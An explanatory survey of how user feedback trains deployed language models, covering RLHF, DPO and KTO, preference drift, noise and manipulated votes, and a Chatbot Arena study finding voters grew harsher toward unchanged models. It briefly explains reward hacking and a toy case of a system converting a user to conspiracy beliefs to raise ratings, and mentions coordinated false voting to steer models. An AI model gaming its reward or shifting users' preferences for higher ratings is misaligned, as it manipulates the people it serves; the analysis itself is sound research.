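# Changing user preferences, noise and manipulation in the feedback that trains deployed language models

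## Why one change in user feedback has several possible causes

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece of it after another. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Companies keep training these models after release, partly on user feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a vote for the better of two replies, or a programmer's decision to keep or delete a suggested line of code. Training a model to behave as people want is called alignment. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models learn over time, argues that alignment is no longer a one-time step once a model is widely used, because ideas of good behaviour change and people disagree about them.

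A change in feedback may often reflect a change in what users want, and training on the feedback then makes sense. But votes can also shift because different people are voting, because people click carelessly, because they like an answer that flatters them, because the model has changed its users, or because somebody is voting to steer it. The right responses to these causes differ and sometimes conflict. For example, training the model on the new votes serves users if their tastes have really changed, but if the votes come from a campaign of false voting, it lets the campaigners influence the model.

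### From votes to a new model

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, for example by voting, while companies infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Before a release, it also looks at usage patterns in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the candidate model while the others keep the old one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on implicit feedback. Its Tab model proposes the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has a very large record of which proposals people accepted.

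In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot using the heart emojis that users leave on its messages. They class the heart as an implicit signal, although users leave one deliberately, by pressing and holding the message. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the signal depends on the few users who leave them. All other messages count as zeros, which makes silence and dislike indistinguishable in the training data.

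Ratings also differ in what they measure. A thumbs-up is an absolute judgment that an answer was good enough. A vote between two answers is a relative judgment, so a user can prefer one answer while thinking both are poor.

The best-known method for training a model on such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then ask people to choose between pairs of its answers, and use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for changing too much from where it started this stage. Because the score is only a proxy for what people want, the language model may learn to raise it in ways its trainers did not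 intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model usually connects scores with votes. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, then

P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = exp r(x, a₁) / [exp r(x, a₁) + exp r(x, a₂)]

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Because the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. If users' standards rise equally for every answer, their thumbs ratings will therefore fall, but their votes between pairs will stay the same.

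Two newer methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes its scores from the language model itself. To score an answer, DPO divides the probability the model gives it by the probability a stored copy of the starting model gives it, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and multiplies the result by a constant, β, that controls how closely the model keeps to the copy. DPO then puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In effect, each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

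DPO needs pairs of answers to compare, but most thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings apply to a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a method that learns from single verdicts of "desirable" or "undesirable", which are cheaper and more plentiful. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Like DPO, KTO compares the model with its starting copy. It pushes desirable answers above a reference point, which is the model's average departure from that copy, and undesirable ones below it. In the paper's tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

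KTO's value curve flattens at both ends, so an example that conflicts sharply with the current model has almost no influence on it. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled data, but they acknowledge that hard examples can also be correct. The first votes after a real change in users' preferences could well be such examples.

After training, the company tests and releases the new version, and users then vote on its answers in the next round. The pace varies widely. Cursor says it releases new Tab models throughout the day, while most providers release a named model every few months. For Composer, its model for longer edits, Cursor receives feedback within an hour of a suggestion.

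### What may have moved

Statisticians and engineers had a name for part of this problem well before chatbots. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct labels. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, split the joint probability of an input x and a label y into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

For a chatbot that does not change, x can stand for what people ask and y for their verdict on the reply. P(x) is the mix of questions, and P(y | x) is the chance of approval for a given question. *Learning under Concept Drift* counts a change in either as drift. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) say this loose usage causes confusion. They reserve "concept drift" for a change in P(y | x) and call a change in P(x) data drift. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes*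 (2025) gives the example of a news site whose readers may lose interest in a subject, or may keep their interests while the supply of articles changes.

The narrower usage of "concept drift" suits user feedback better. If people begin to ask a chatbot harder questions, approval will fall even though nobody's judgment has changed. Monitoring only the questions would not show whether judgments have changed, because, as Pham and colleagues point out, detectors that monitor only inputs miss any concept drift that happens while the inputs stay the same.

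Preference drift is concept drift in which the label is a human judgment. It is a real change over time in which answers people want, or in how good an answer must be to satisfy them. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists several sources of drift, including new information, cultural trends and changes in who makes up the audience. It also notes that a training method that assumes fixed preferences will treat such changes as errors in the labels. The paper's own method gives older votes less weight.

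A change in the audience deserves a name of its own, though, because it can happen while every single person's preferences stay put. Call it pool change. With two groups of voters who cast shares w₁ and w₂ of the votes, the overall chance of approval is

P(y | x) = w₁ P₁(y | x) + w₂ P₂(y | x)

Preference drift changes P₁ or P₂, while a pool change alters only the shares. The two look identical in data that contain only questions and verdicts. A company might want to respond to both, but in different ways, because after a pool change the original users still want what they wanted before.

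Feedback noise is error in votes that has no consistent direction, such as slips of the thumb, inattention, or near-indifference between two answers. Biased feedback consists of sincere votes that consistently favour something other than quality, such as agreement with the user or flattery. The same source can produce either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers the mood and strain of paid raters. If these effects are independent from rater to rater and centred on the raters' stable preferences, they average out over a large number of votes. But if stressful working conditions shift many raters' votes in the same direction for a long time, averaging does not remove the shift. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and does not claim to have found the effect in any deployed model.

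Manipulated feedback consists of votes that people cast to change a model or a ranking, regardless of what they think of the answer. Some technical work groups it with noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), for instance, models distracted annotators and malicious alteration of the records as one process that flips true preferences with a probability that depends on the example. This approach may work for repairing a data set, but it obscures the main difference when diagnosing the cause, which is that a manipulator chooses which votes to change.

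Induced drift occurs when a model changes the user preferences it is being trained on. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) studies this problem for recommendations, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises it more generally. In the 2024 paper's toy example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it runs for more than two steps. Judging every step by Bob's original preferences removes that incentive, but if Bob had started as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

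Bob's later votes are honest and accurate reports of what he now wants. A check for bots or careless clicking would find nothing wrong with them.

### One fall in approval, four explanations

In an invented example, a company leaves a model unchanged for three months, and its approval rate, the share of votes that are thumbs-up, falls from 80% to 72%. Each change in the table below would produce exactly that fall. The last column shows how the same change would affect one weak answer that previously had a 20% approval rate.

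| What happened | Arithmetic | Approval now | The weak answer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference drift: every user became 8 points harsher | 80 − 8 | 72% | 12% |
| Pool change: a new group, which approves 60% of the time, casts 40% of the votes | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 | 72% | depends on the newcomers |
| Manipulation: automatic downvotes replaced 10% of the votes | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 | 72% | 18% |
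| Noise: random slips flipped 13.3% of the votes | 0.867 × 80 + 0.133 × 20 | 72% | 28% |

A change in the questions could also explain the result. If a fifth of them now came from harder tasks with 40% approval, and approval on the rest stayed at 80%, the total would again be 72% (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40), with the same voters and standards. A mixture of all these causes could also produce the same total.

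Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help identify why the approval rate fell. With a thousand votes in each period, the fall is already more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation, and a million votes would only make the 72% more precise. Several unknowns affect the approval rate, and that one number is not enough to determine them all. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) reports the same limit for software that estimates flow rates from sensor readings, where the two kinds of drift "cannot be distinguished by analyzing y only".

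Average approval is the same under each explanation, but approval of the weak answer falls under drift and rises under random slips, as the table's last column shows. A frozen reference therefore helps tell the explanations apart. This is a model or stored answer that never changes and that people judge repeatedly. Using stored answers to stored questions also rules out a change in what people ask as the cause.

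Asking a user to rate the same answer twice within a short time measures noise. If each vote has a 13.3% chance of flipping, a user with a settled opinion would contradict themselves in about 23% of such pairs (2 × 0.133 × 0.867). Under the other explanations in the table, honest users should contradict themselves no more than they did before.

Knowing who cast each vote is even more useful, because it lets a company follow the same people over time. If each returning voter's approval rate has fallen by 8 points, standards have changed. If returning voters still approve of 80% of answers but newcomers approve of only 60%, the pool of voters has changed. A cluster of accounts that approve of nothing, while other accounts vote as they always did, suggests manipulation. Random slips pull everyone's approval rate towards 50%, so a user who used to approve of 30% of answers would now approve of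 35%. Voter identity alone is not enough to detect induced drift, which requires comparing people who use the model with similar people who do not, ideally with access assigned at random.

Timing is weaker evidence of the cause. A sudden change may come from a burst of automatic votes or from a new group of users after a launch in another country, but it can also be sincere, for instance when a rival releases a better model. What users do after voting is also partial evidence. Users who are really dissatisfied should ask the question again or discard the code more often, but there is no reason to expect this after an accidental or automatic downvote. However, these actions are themselves implicit feedback and can also drift.

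According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference data available for analysis often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters, and they usually lack records of what a rater had seen before or how long they had worked. How much of this information companies hold is a separate question.

### What random flipping can do to a majority

Noise differs from the other causes in one respect that is easy to prove. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard model of it, in which each recorded preference has a probability e, below one half, of being the reverse of the true one. Let p be the true share of people who prefer answer A to answer B. A recorded vote for A comes either from a supporter of A whose vote survived or from a supporter of B whose vote flipped, so the recorded share is

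(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Flipping at a rate e multiplies the majority's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. As long as e is below one half, that factor is positive, so the majority shrinks but remains a majority. At 13.3% the factor is 0.733, so a majority of 80% falls to 72%, which is 22 points above an even split instead of 30.

In the setting that Chowdhury and colleagues analyse, the shrinkage raises the bound on the trained model's error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), which is 1.36 when e is 13.3%. Since the bound falls with the square root of the number of votes, a developer would need about 1.9 times as many votes to restore the original bound.

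The guarantee applies only to the expected share of votes, so in a sample of twenty a narrow majority can easily lose by chance. It also assumes the same flip rate for all votes. Suppose 80% of users truly approve of one answer and 70% of another, but slips reverse 30% of the votes on the first answer (perhaps because it is long and people skim it) and 5% of the votes on the second. The recorded approval rates are then 62% and 68%, so the second answer ranks higher, although both still have majority approval.

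A majority in the votes also doesn't guarantee a majority in the trained model's output. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO's best solution can produce the minority's answer more often if the starting copy already favoured that answer strongly enough. With β at 0.1 and a 55% majority, the starting copy must make the minority's answer about 7.4 times as probable as the majority's. If random mistakes flip 13.3% of the votes, the majority shrinks to 53.7% and the required ratio falls to 4.3.

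Drift and coordinated voting can reverse a majority that random noise would only shrink. If A again starts with 55% of the votes, randomly flipping 10% of all votes leaves it with 54%, and flipping 40% leaves it with 51%. But if six people in every hundred switch from A to B, A falls to 49% and loses. A also loses, with 49.5%, if a group replaces a randomly chosen tenth of all votes with votes for B. Biased feedback can have the same effect because its errors also favor one side. Consistent with this arithmetic, the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that corrupting preference labels in a targeted pattern did far more damage than uniform noise at the same rate.

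Real annotations may contain more directed error than the noise model allows. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF data sets and found that people's inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. When the most inconsistent annotators were removed, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If their errors were purely random, removing them should rarely change the majority verdict when each prompt has many votes. But inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the rest, so some verdicts may have flipped because removing them changed the mix of views.

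## Chatbot Arena: voters became harsher towards models that had not changed

Chatbot Arena is a free public website where visitors compare anonymous language models. A visitor types any question, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and then sees the models' names. The research organisation LMSYS ran the site, now called Arena, in its early years. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get a large crowd to mark by one scheme, but anyone can choose between two answers. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula.

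The first three buttons record relative verdicts. "Both are bad", which LMSYS added on 29 April 2023, records an absolute one, because the voter rejects both answers regardless of which is better. Arena therefore collected both kinds of verdict on the same answers. It also kept including many models in its comparisons for months after better ones had arrived. This gave the site a large set of frozen references, although nobody had planned it as an experiment.

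In a November preprint, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used this accident to check whether people's verdicts on unchanged models had changed. They kept only the votes in the public log that compared two models with fixed versions. Of the 129 models in the log, 33 were dated releases that their makers present as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 had published weights (the numbers that define a model). They dropped the other 23 because their names could refer to a newer model from one month to the next. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

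### When a voter rejects both answers

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with three quantities. The voter perceives answer A as having quality q_a and answer B as having quality q_b, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise prefers the better answer. Suppose a voter rates the two answers 6 and 4 out of 10. With a threshold of 5, the vote goes to A. If the threshold rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter still thinks A is better by the same margin.

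For a fixed pair of models, voters can press this button more often for three reasons. They may raise their threshold, which is preference drift. They may read more closely and notice more faults, which lowers q_a and q_b even though the answers haven't changed. Or the answers may actually be worse, for instance because people now ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues call a voter "pickier" in either of the first two cases. Closer reading is a borderline case of preference drift, because the voter wants the same thing as before but has become better at noticing when it is missing.

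### The trend within each pair

The overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. But the models improved so much over those months that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. If voters had kept the same standards, they should have rejected far fewer answers.

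To remove the effect of better models, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that compares each pair only with itself:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline of the pair + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own baseline, known as a fixed effect. Voters may reject two weak models in a third of their battles and two strong ones in a tenth, and the baselines account for that difference. Only a change over time within a pair affects β, and pairs with many votes over a long period count for more.

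The estimate of β is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, compared with an average rejection rate of 17.1%. The standard error allows for events that affect every vote in a given week, such as a news story, and would have been less than half as large otherwise.

A simpler comparison, without regression, uses the fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came on average 5.3 months after the earlier ones.

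The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and at least half of the votes were on pairs that Arena kept in circulation for about two months or less, so the measured rise over fifteen months combines many shorter, overlapping rises. Among the few pairs that lasted six months or more, mostly open models from 2023, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

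### The preferred answer stayed the same

The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, those for one answer or the other, which fell by 1.62 points a month while ties hardly changed. The stronger model in a pair won about two thirds of the decisive votes, and in 2024 that share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the seven and a half months of 2024 in the log, the 95% interval for the total change in that share runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

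This result is evidence against noise as the explanation. If 13.3% of voters had begun to press A when they meant B and vice versa, as in the invented example where approval fell from 80% to 72%, the stronger model's share would have dropped from 66.5% to about 62%. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share did fall, by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, before settling 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The claim that relative verdicts held steady therefore rests on the 2024 data.

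They might not have held steady. A higher threshold removes some comparisons from the decisive votes, and if the stronger model had won an unusually large share of those, its share of the remaining decisive votes would have fallen.

A change in how often voters choose "both are bad" can still affect a ranking, depending on how the ranking counts those votes. Chen and colleagues' main ratings count such a vote as half a win for each model. If the stronger model in a pair wins two thirds of the decisive votes and 64% of votes are decisive, its score is 60.7%, which corresponds to a lead of about 75 rating points. If only 50% are decisive, the score falls to 58.3% and the lead to about 58 points, even though voters' preferences between the two models have not changed. In practice the effect on the order was small, since ratings that leave out all ties correlate at 0.999 with the main ones.

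Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue on other grounds in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that votes without a winner should not pull two ratings together. When they ignored these votes in updating the ratings, their predictions of later battles on three Arena data sets improved by a relative 1 to 3%. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy questions, but how close the two models' ratings were hardly mattered. Because votes without a winner depend a good deal on the question, a changing mix of questions is a serious alternative to the explanation that voters became pickier.

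### Tests of the rival explanations

Chen and colleagues re-estimated the trend under conditions that should have weakened or removed it if something other than the voters were responsible.

| Rival explanation | Comparison | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder questions | Adjusted for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
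| Harder questions | Easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Altered models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Altered models | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| New interface | Within periods between the eleven major page changes | 2.61 |
| New interface | Within periods between any of the 56 page changes | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Same identifier over time | 1.90 |
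| Different voters | Same identifier on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Different voters | First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

**Questions.** A language model had labelled every question in the log by the same written criteria, so a difficulty tag means the same thing in both years. Adjusting for the tags barely changes the trend, which is positive in each of the seven most common languages. But the log contains only tags and counts, not the text of the questions, so questions could have become harder in ways the tags miss. Chen and colleagues estimated how large such a change would have to be to cancel the trend. They assumed that hidden features of the questions mattered as much as the observed ones, relative to how much of the variation in votes each explains. Under that assumption, all features together would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation as the observed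 ones do. The most direct check would use identical questions. The closest substitute in the log is a set of questions flagged as recurring often. For these, the estimate is 1.61 points, but the standard error of 0.96 is too large to exclude zero.

**Models.** A fixed version of a model can still behave differently if its host changes the hidden instructions, or the randomness or maximum length of its output. These changes often affect how much a model writes, so Chen and colleagues measured the length of each model's answers over time. Only 8 of the 40 models they checked passed their stability test. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct, for example, grew by 5.9% a month, and those from gpt-4-0125-preview shrank by 4.0%. Among pairs of stable models the trend is 1.16 points, which is clearly above zero but about a third lower than the main estimate. Altered models may have caused part of the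 rise, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the stable models also come from different months than the rest. The test would also miss any change that lowered quality without affecting length.

**Interface.** The site's code is public, so Chen and colleagues could date every edit to the voting page. If a redesign had made the fourth button more tempting, rejections should have jumped on that date. The jumps at the eleven major edits averaged 1.6 points, up or down, the same as at 36 arbitrary dates. The trend between edits ranges from 1.03 to 2.61 points depending on how finely the time is divided, so this test supports a rise but doesn't establish its size. Rejections also jumped sharply in the last week of the log, when daily traffic rose by almost 30%, and this jump remains unexplained. Leaving that week out lowers the main estimate to 1.56.

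Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers over at least a month and found that rejections rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. A change in who votes would not by itself produce this rise, so it cannot account for the whole trend. In the strictest comparison, where one identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise is 2.30 points, although this rests on 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. Part of the rise within voters may come from practice on the site, since adjusting for the number of earlier votes reduces the 1.90 to 1.50.

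LMSYS derived the identifiers from network addresses, however, so people in a household or an office may share one, and someone who votes from home and from work has two. If many addresses passed from lenient users to strict ones, votes under the same identifier would become harsher even if no individual voter did. Long-lived identifiers also make up only 6% of the total, though they account for 29% of the votes.

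A newcomer's first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than a newcomer's first vote on the same pair in May 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest that later arrivals had higher standards because they had already used better AI elsewhere. They acknowledge that later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people, perhaps with harder tasks, which would be pool change. Newcomers have no earlier votes for comparison, so it is impossible to separate the two explanations using the log.

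Chen and colleagues did not test for coordinated voting. The rise is still 1.65 points after dropping the most active 1% of identifiers, which cast 22% of the votes, so it did not come from a few very busy accounts. Hidden names and assigned pairs also make it harder to target a particular model. But a program that pressed "both are bad" from many addresses would have raised rejections for every model, and the only evidence against this explanation is indirect, from voters whom the study followed over time. Arena tests for anomalous voters, but it does so by checking whether an individual's votes differ from past votes on the same pairs.

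### Using other models to correct for the drift

If voters became pickier in general, their verdicts on some models should predict the change in their verdicts on others. Chen and colleagues checked this with the eighteen fixed models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each one they took the following steps:

1. They set aside every pair that included the model.
2. From the remaining fixed pairs, they estimated how much higher or lower the rejection rate was in each calendar month, again comparing each pair only with itself.
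3. They subtracted these month effects from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. They measured whatever trend was left.

In an invented example, rejections on one model's pairs rise from 12% in January to 19% in May, while rejections on pairs without that model rise by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from the model's 7-point rise leaves one point that may have something to do with the model itself.

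Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models showed a significant rise, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. A company that monitored only one of those seventeen would have concluded that its model was deteriorating. After the correction, the average trend was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result among eighteen models. These four models are the sensible ones to check for a real change.

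The method works because different causes affect different sets of pairs. If a provider quietly altered one model, or a group of voters set out to damage it, rejections would rise on that model's pairs and stay level on most others. Voters apply their standards to every pair they see, so pickier voters raise rejections everywhere. But harder questions, a redesigned page or a new site-wide limit on answer length would also affect every pair. The correction shows that the cause was shared, and the conclusion that voters became harsher depends on the earlier tests that made the other shared causes unlikely.

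### A higher bar or a closer look

Voters may have raised their threshold or started reading more closely, but the log can't be used to distinguish these explanations because both lead to the same click. Chiang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that voters had room to read more carefully. They had graduate students recheck 160 battles using search engines, spending three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the crowd in 73 to 83% of cases and with each other in 79 to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

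The students also chose the stronger model more often than the crowd did. For instance, they preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 87 to 89% of battles, compared with 81% for the crowd. If Arena's voters had come to read more like these students, the stronger model's share of decisive votes would probably have risen, but in 2024 it stayed flat. This is only weak evidence for a higher threshold, because the comparison covers just two match-ups.

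Chen and colleagues explain the higher threshold with adaptation-level theory, a psychological theory from the 1960s that people judge each thing against a running average of what they have experienced. On this view, better models raise the average and so make an old answer look worse. A single encounter should make little difference, and voters who had just seen a strong model were indeed no harsher in their next battle. But the average quality of the models on Arena had a 0.99 correlation with the date, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. The arrival of a new top model did not have a consistent effect either. Rejections fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024 and rose by 5 points when GPT-4o appeared in May.

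Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to settle whether exposure to stronger AI raises people's standards. Some people would use a stronger AI for a while and others a weaker one, and then everyone would rate the same saved answers. If exposure does raise standards, a company's new releases are part of the reason voters judge its old models more harshly, and some of the drift on Arena would count as induced drift.

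### Scales that drifted the other way

Absolute ratings of people and products had drifted long before chatbots, mostly upwards. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) notes that average ratings on oDesk, a marketplace for freelance work, rose by a full star in seven years. In *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), Filippas, Horton and Golden attribute at least 35 to 45% of such a rise in one online marketplace to raters lowering their standards, and some of the rest to customers being more satisfied. They argue that raters lowered their standards because giving a bad rating has negative consequences for the rater. A new feedback system in the marketplace supports this explanation. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public.

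Arena voters have no such reason to be lenient, because their votes are anonymous and a model cannot refuse the next job. This may be why the drift there went in the opposite direction, although in both cases the meaning of the labels changed while the labels themselves stayed the same.

One remedy is to reword the rating labels. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), by Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari, reports a randomised trial on a large online labour market in which clients rated freelancers on a scale weighted towards emphatic praise, with phrases like "the best I have ever hired". Ratings became less inflated and distinguished better between freelancers. For AI, though, such phrases would make ratings depend on what the user has already tried, which seems to be what has been changing. Comparing responses with fixed reference answers avoids this problem.

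### Later votes from Arena

Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on more recent votes, and changes to the site make that difficult. The most promising data are 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, which LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes. They include the full text that the older log lacks, so researchers could compare verdicts on identical questions. But they cover only about three months, and the site launched a new interface partway through. In the new version, people can continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting, and about 30% of the votes come from such continuations. If the previous verdict was "both are bad", the next two models receive the rejected answers as context, which could well affect how they perform. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which analyses the same release, adds that voters are anonymous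 and can be grouped only by the language of their questions. Researchers therefore could not repeat the test that followed individual identifiers.

Since May 2026, the rankings have also included votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into battles, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The site counts only votes for A or B from these chats, not the fourth button. This suits a ranking, but these votes contain no absolute verdicts.

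LMArena makes its scores comparable over time by setting the score of mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 to 1114 each time it computes the ranking and measuring every other model from there. Bradley-Terry scores capture only differences between models, so this anchor fixes the scale but does not show whether voters find any of the answers acceptable. It would not have revealed the drift that Chen and colleagues found.

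*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day arena with the same four buttons as Chatbot Arena, held online and at a conference in San Francisco. Of its 1,291 valid votes, 129 (10%) were "both are bad". This is only a rough comparison, and it is not evidence about the trend, because the models and voters were different and the arena lasted only four days. It is unknown whether standards kept rising after August 2024, or how far the result applies beyond Chatbot Arena's visitors, whom Chiang and colleagues expected to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

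### What frozen references would settle for a company

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to each answer on its own, so this kind of drift affects the ratings directly. Chen and colleagues point out that people in 2024 would be more likely to reject an answer that similar people accepted in 2023. A developer who trains a model on several years of these ratings, for example with KTO, would be combining labels based on different standards. Choices between two answers, which DPO uses, should be much less affected.

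If users' needs have really grown, Chen and colleagues argue, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that, so they recommend reporting the raw figure alongside one corrected for drift. Engineers can use the corrected figure to see whether the model has become worse, and the raw figure to see how many people are content with it now.

In the invented example, approval fell from 80% to 72% over three months although the company did not change its model. The unchanged model is already a frozen reference of the kind Arena had, but the questions it received kept changing. Suppose the company had also stored a few hundred questions with their answers, some good and some weak, and kept showing them to a random sample of users. If approval of the stored answers held steady while live approval fell, the cause would be the questions or how the company was running the model. If approval of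 the stored answers also fell by 8 points, neither of those could explain the drop, and the possible causes would be preference drift, pool change, manipulation and noise.

Approval of the weak answers, initially 20%, could narrow the list further, because it would end at a different level under uniform harshness, automatic downvotes and random slips. About 500 votes on such answers in each period would be enough to tell the levels apart. Asking users to choose between a good stored answer and a weak one would provide a second check, because random slips would shrink the majority for the good answer but uniform harshness would not.

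Neither check would distinguish pool change from preference drift. If newcomers cast 40% of the votes and never approved of the weak answers, approval of those answers would fall to 12% (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0), just as it would if preferences had drifted. Newcomers might also agree with everyone else about which answer is better. The company could tell the two explanations apart only by tracking individual voters, as Chen and colleagues did with network addresses. Even then, it would not know whether its users wanted more or had learned to spot mistakes, and it could not determine from the stored answers alone whether they had learned this from using its own model.

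## Asking the same people again: how much disagreement is noise

Someone whose taste never changes will still sometimes vote differently on the same two answers. Before a company can tell whether its users' preferences have drifted, it needs to know how often users contradict themselves when their preferences haven't changed. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the standard way to measure this, a test-retest study, in which the same person judges the same items again after some time. If the first repeat comes within days, preferences have had little time to change, so most of the disagreement should be noise. If people disagree with their original votes more often in another repeat several months later, the increase may be drift.

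Chatbot Arena votes can't provide this baseline, because a voter who was shown the same two models again was judging new answers to a new question.

### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose that each person has a settled preference between two answers, and that each vote has a probability e of being the reverse of it. Two votes agree if both are right or both are slips, so the expected rate of agreement is

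A = (1 − e)² + e²

With e at 0.10, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A researcher who has measured A can work backwards to the flip rate:

e = ½ [1 − √(2A − 1)]

Now suppose that the same people judge the answers again three months after their first vote, and that a share d of their preferences has reversed. Where a preference stayed the same, the two votes still agree at rate A. Where it reversed, they agree only if exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 1 − A. Agreement over three months is therefore

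A′ = (1 − d)A + d(1 − A), which gives d = (A − A′) / (2A − 1)

If agreement is still 82%, there is no evidence of drift. If it has fallen to 70%, about 19% of the preferences have reversed (0.12 / 0.64). The 12-point fall understates the change because slips make some votes agree even where the preference has reversed.

This figure counts reversals in both directions. If as many people moved from A to B as from B to A, the overall vote would not change, so a company would also need to know which way people moved. It would also need many repeats. With 75 comparisons at each interval, the 19% estimate has a margin of error of about 18 points. With a thousand, the margin is about 5 points, or more if a few people supply most of the comparisons.

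### Ten people, three days later

The most direct retest of preferences between chatbot answers is a small part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on personal information. Participants supplied a profile of themselves and questions from their own ChatGPT history. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to relevant parts of the profile and one without. Participants then compared the two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

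Only ten people returned three days later to judge 75 of the same pairs, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 51 cases. The last column below shows the values calculated from the results using the formula above.

| First judgment | Same side three days later | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
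| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for overall agreement would run from about 57% to 79%. They came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger. Strong preferences should be more stable than weak ones, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, but a 15-point gap could easily arise by chance in a sample this small.

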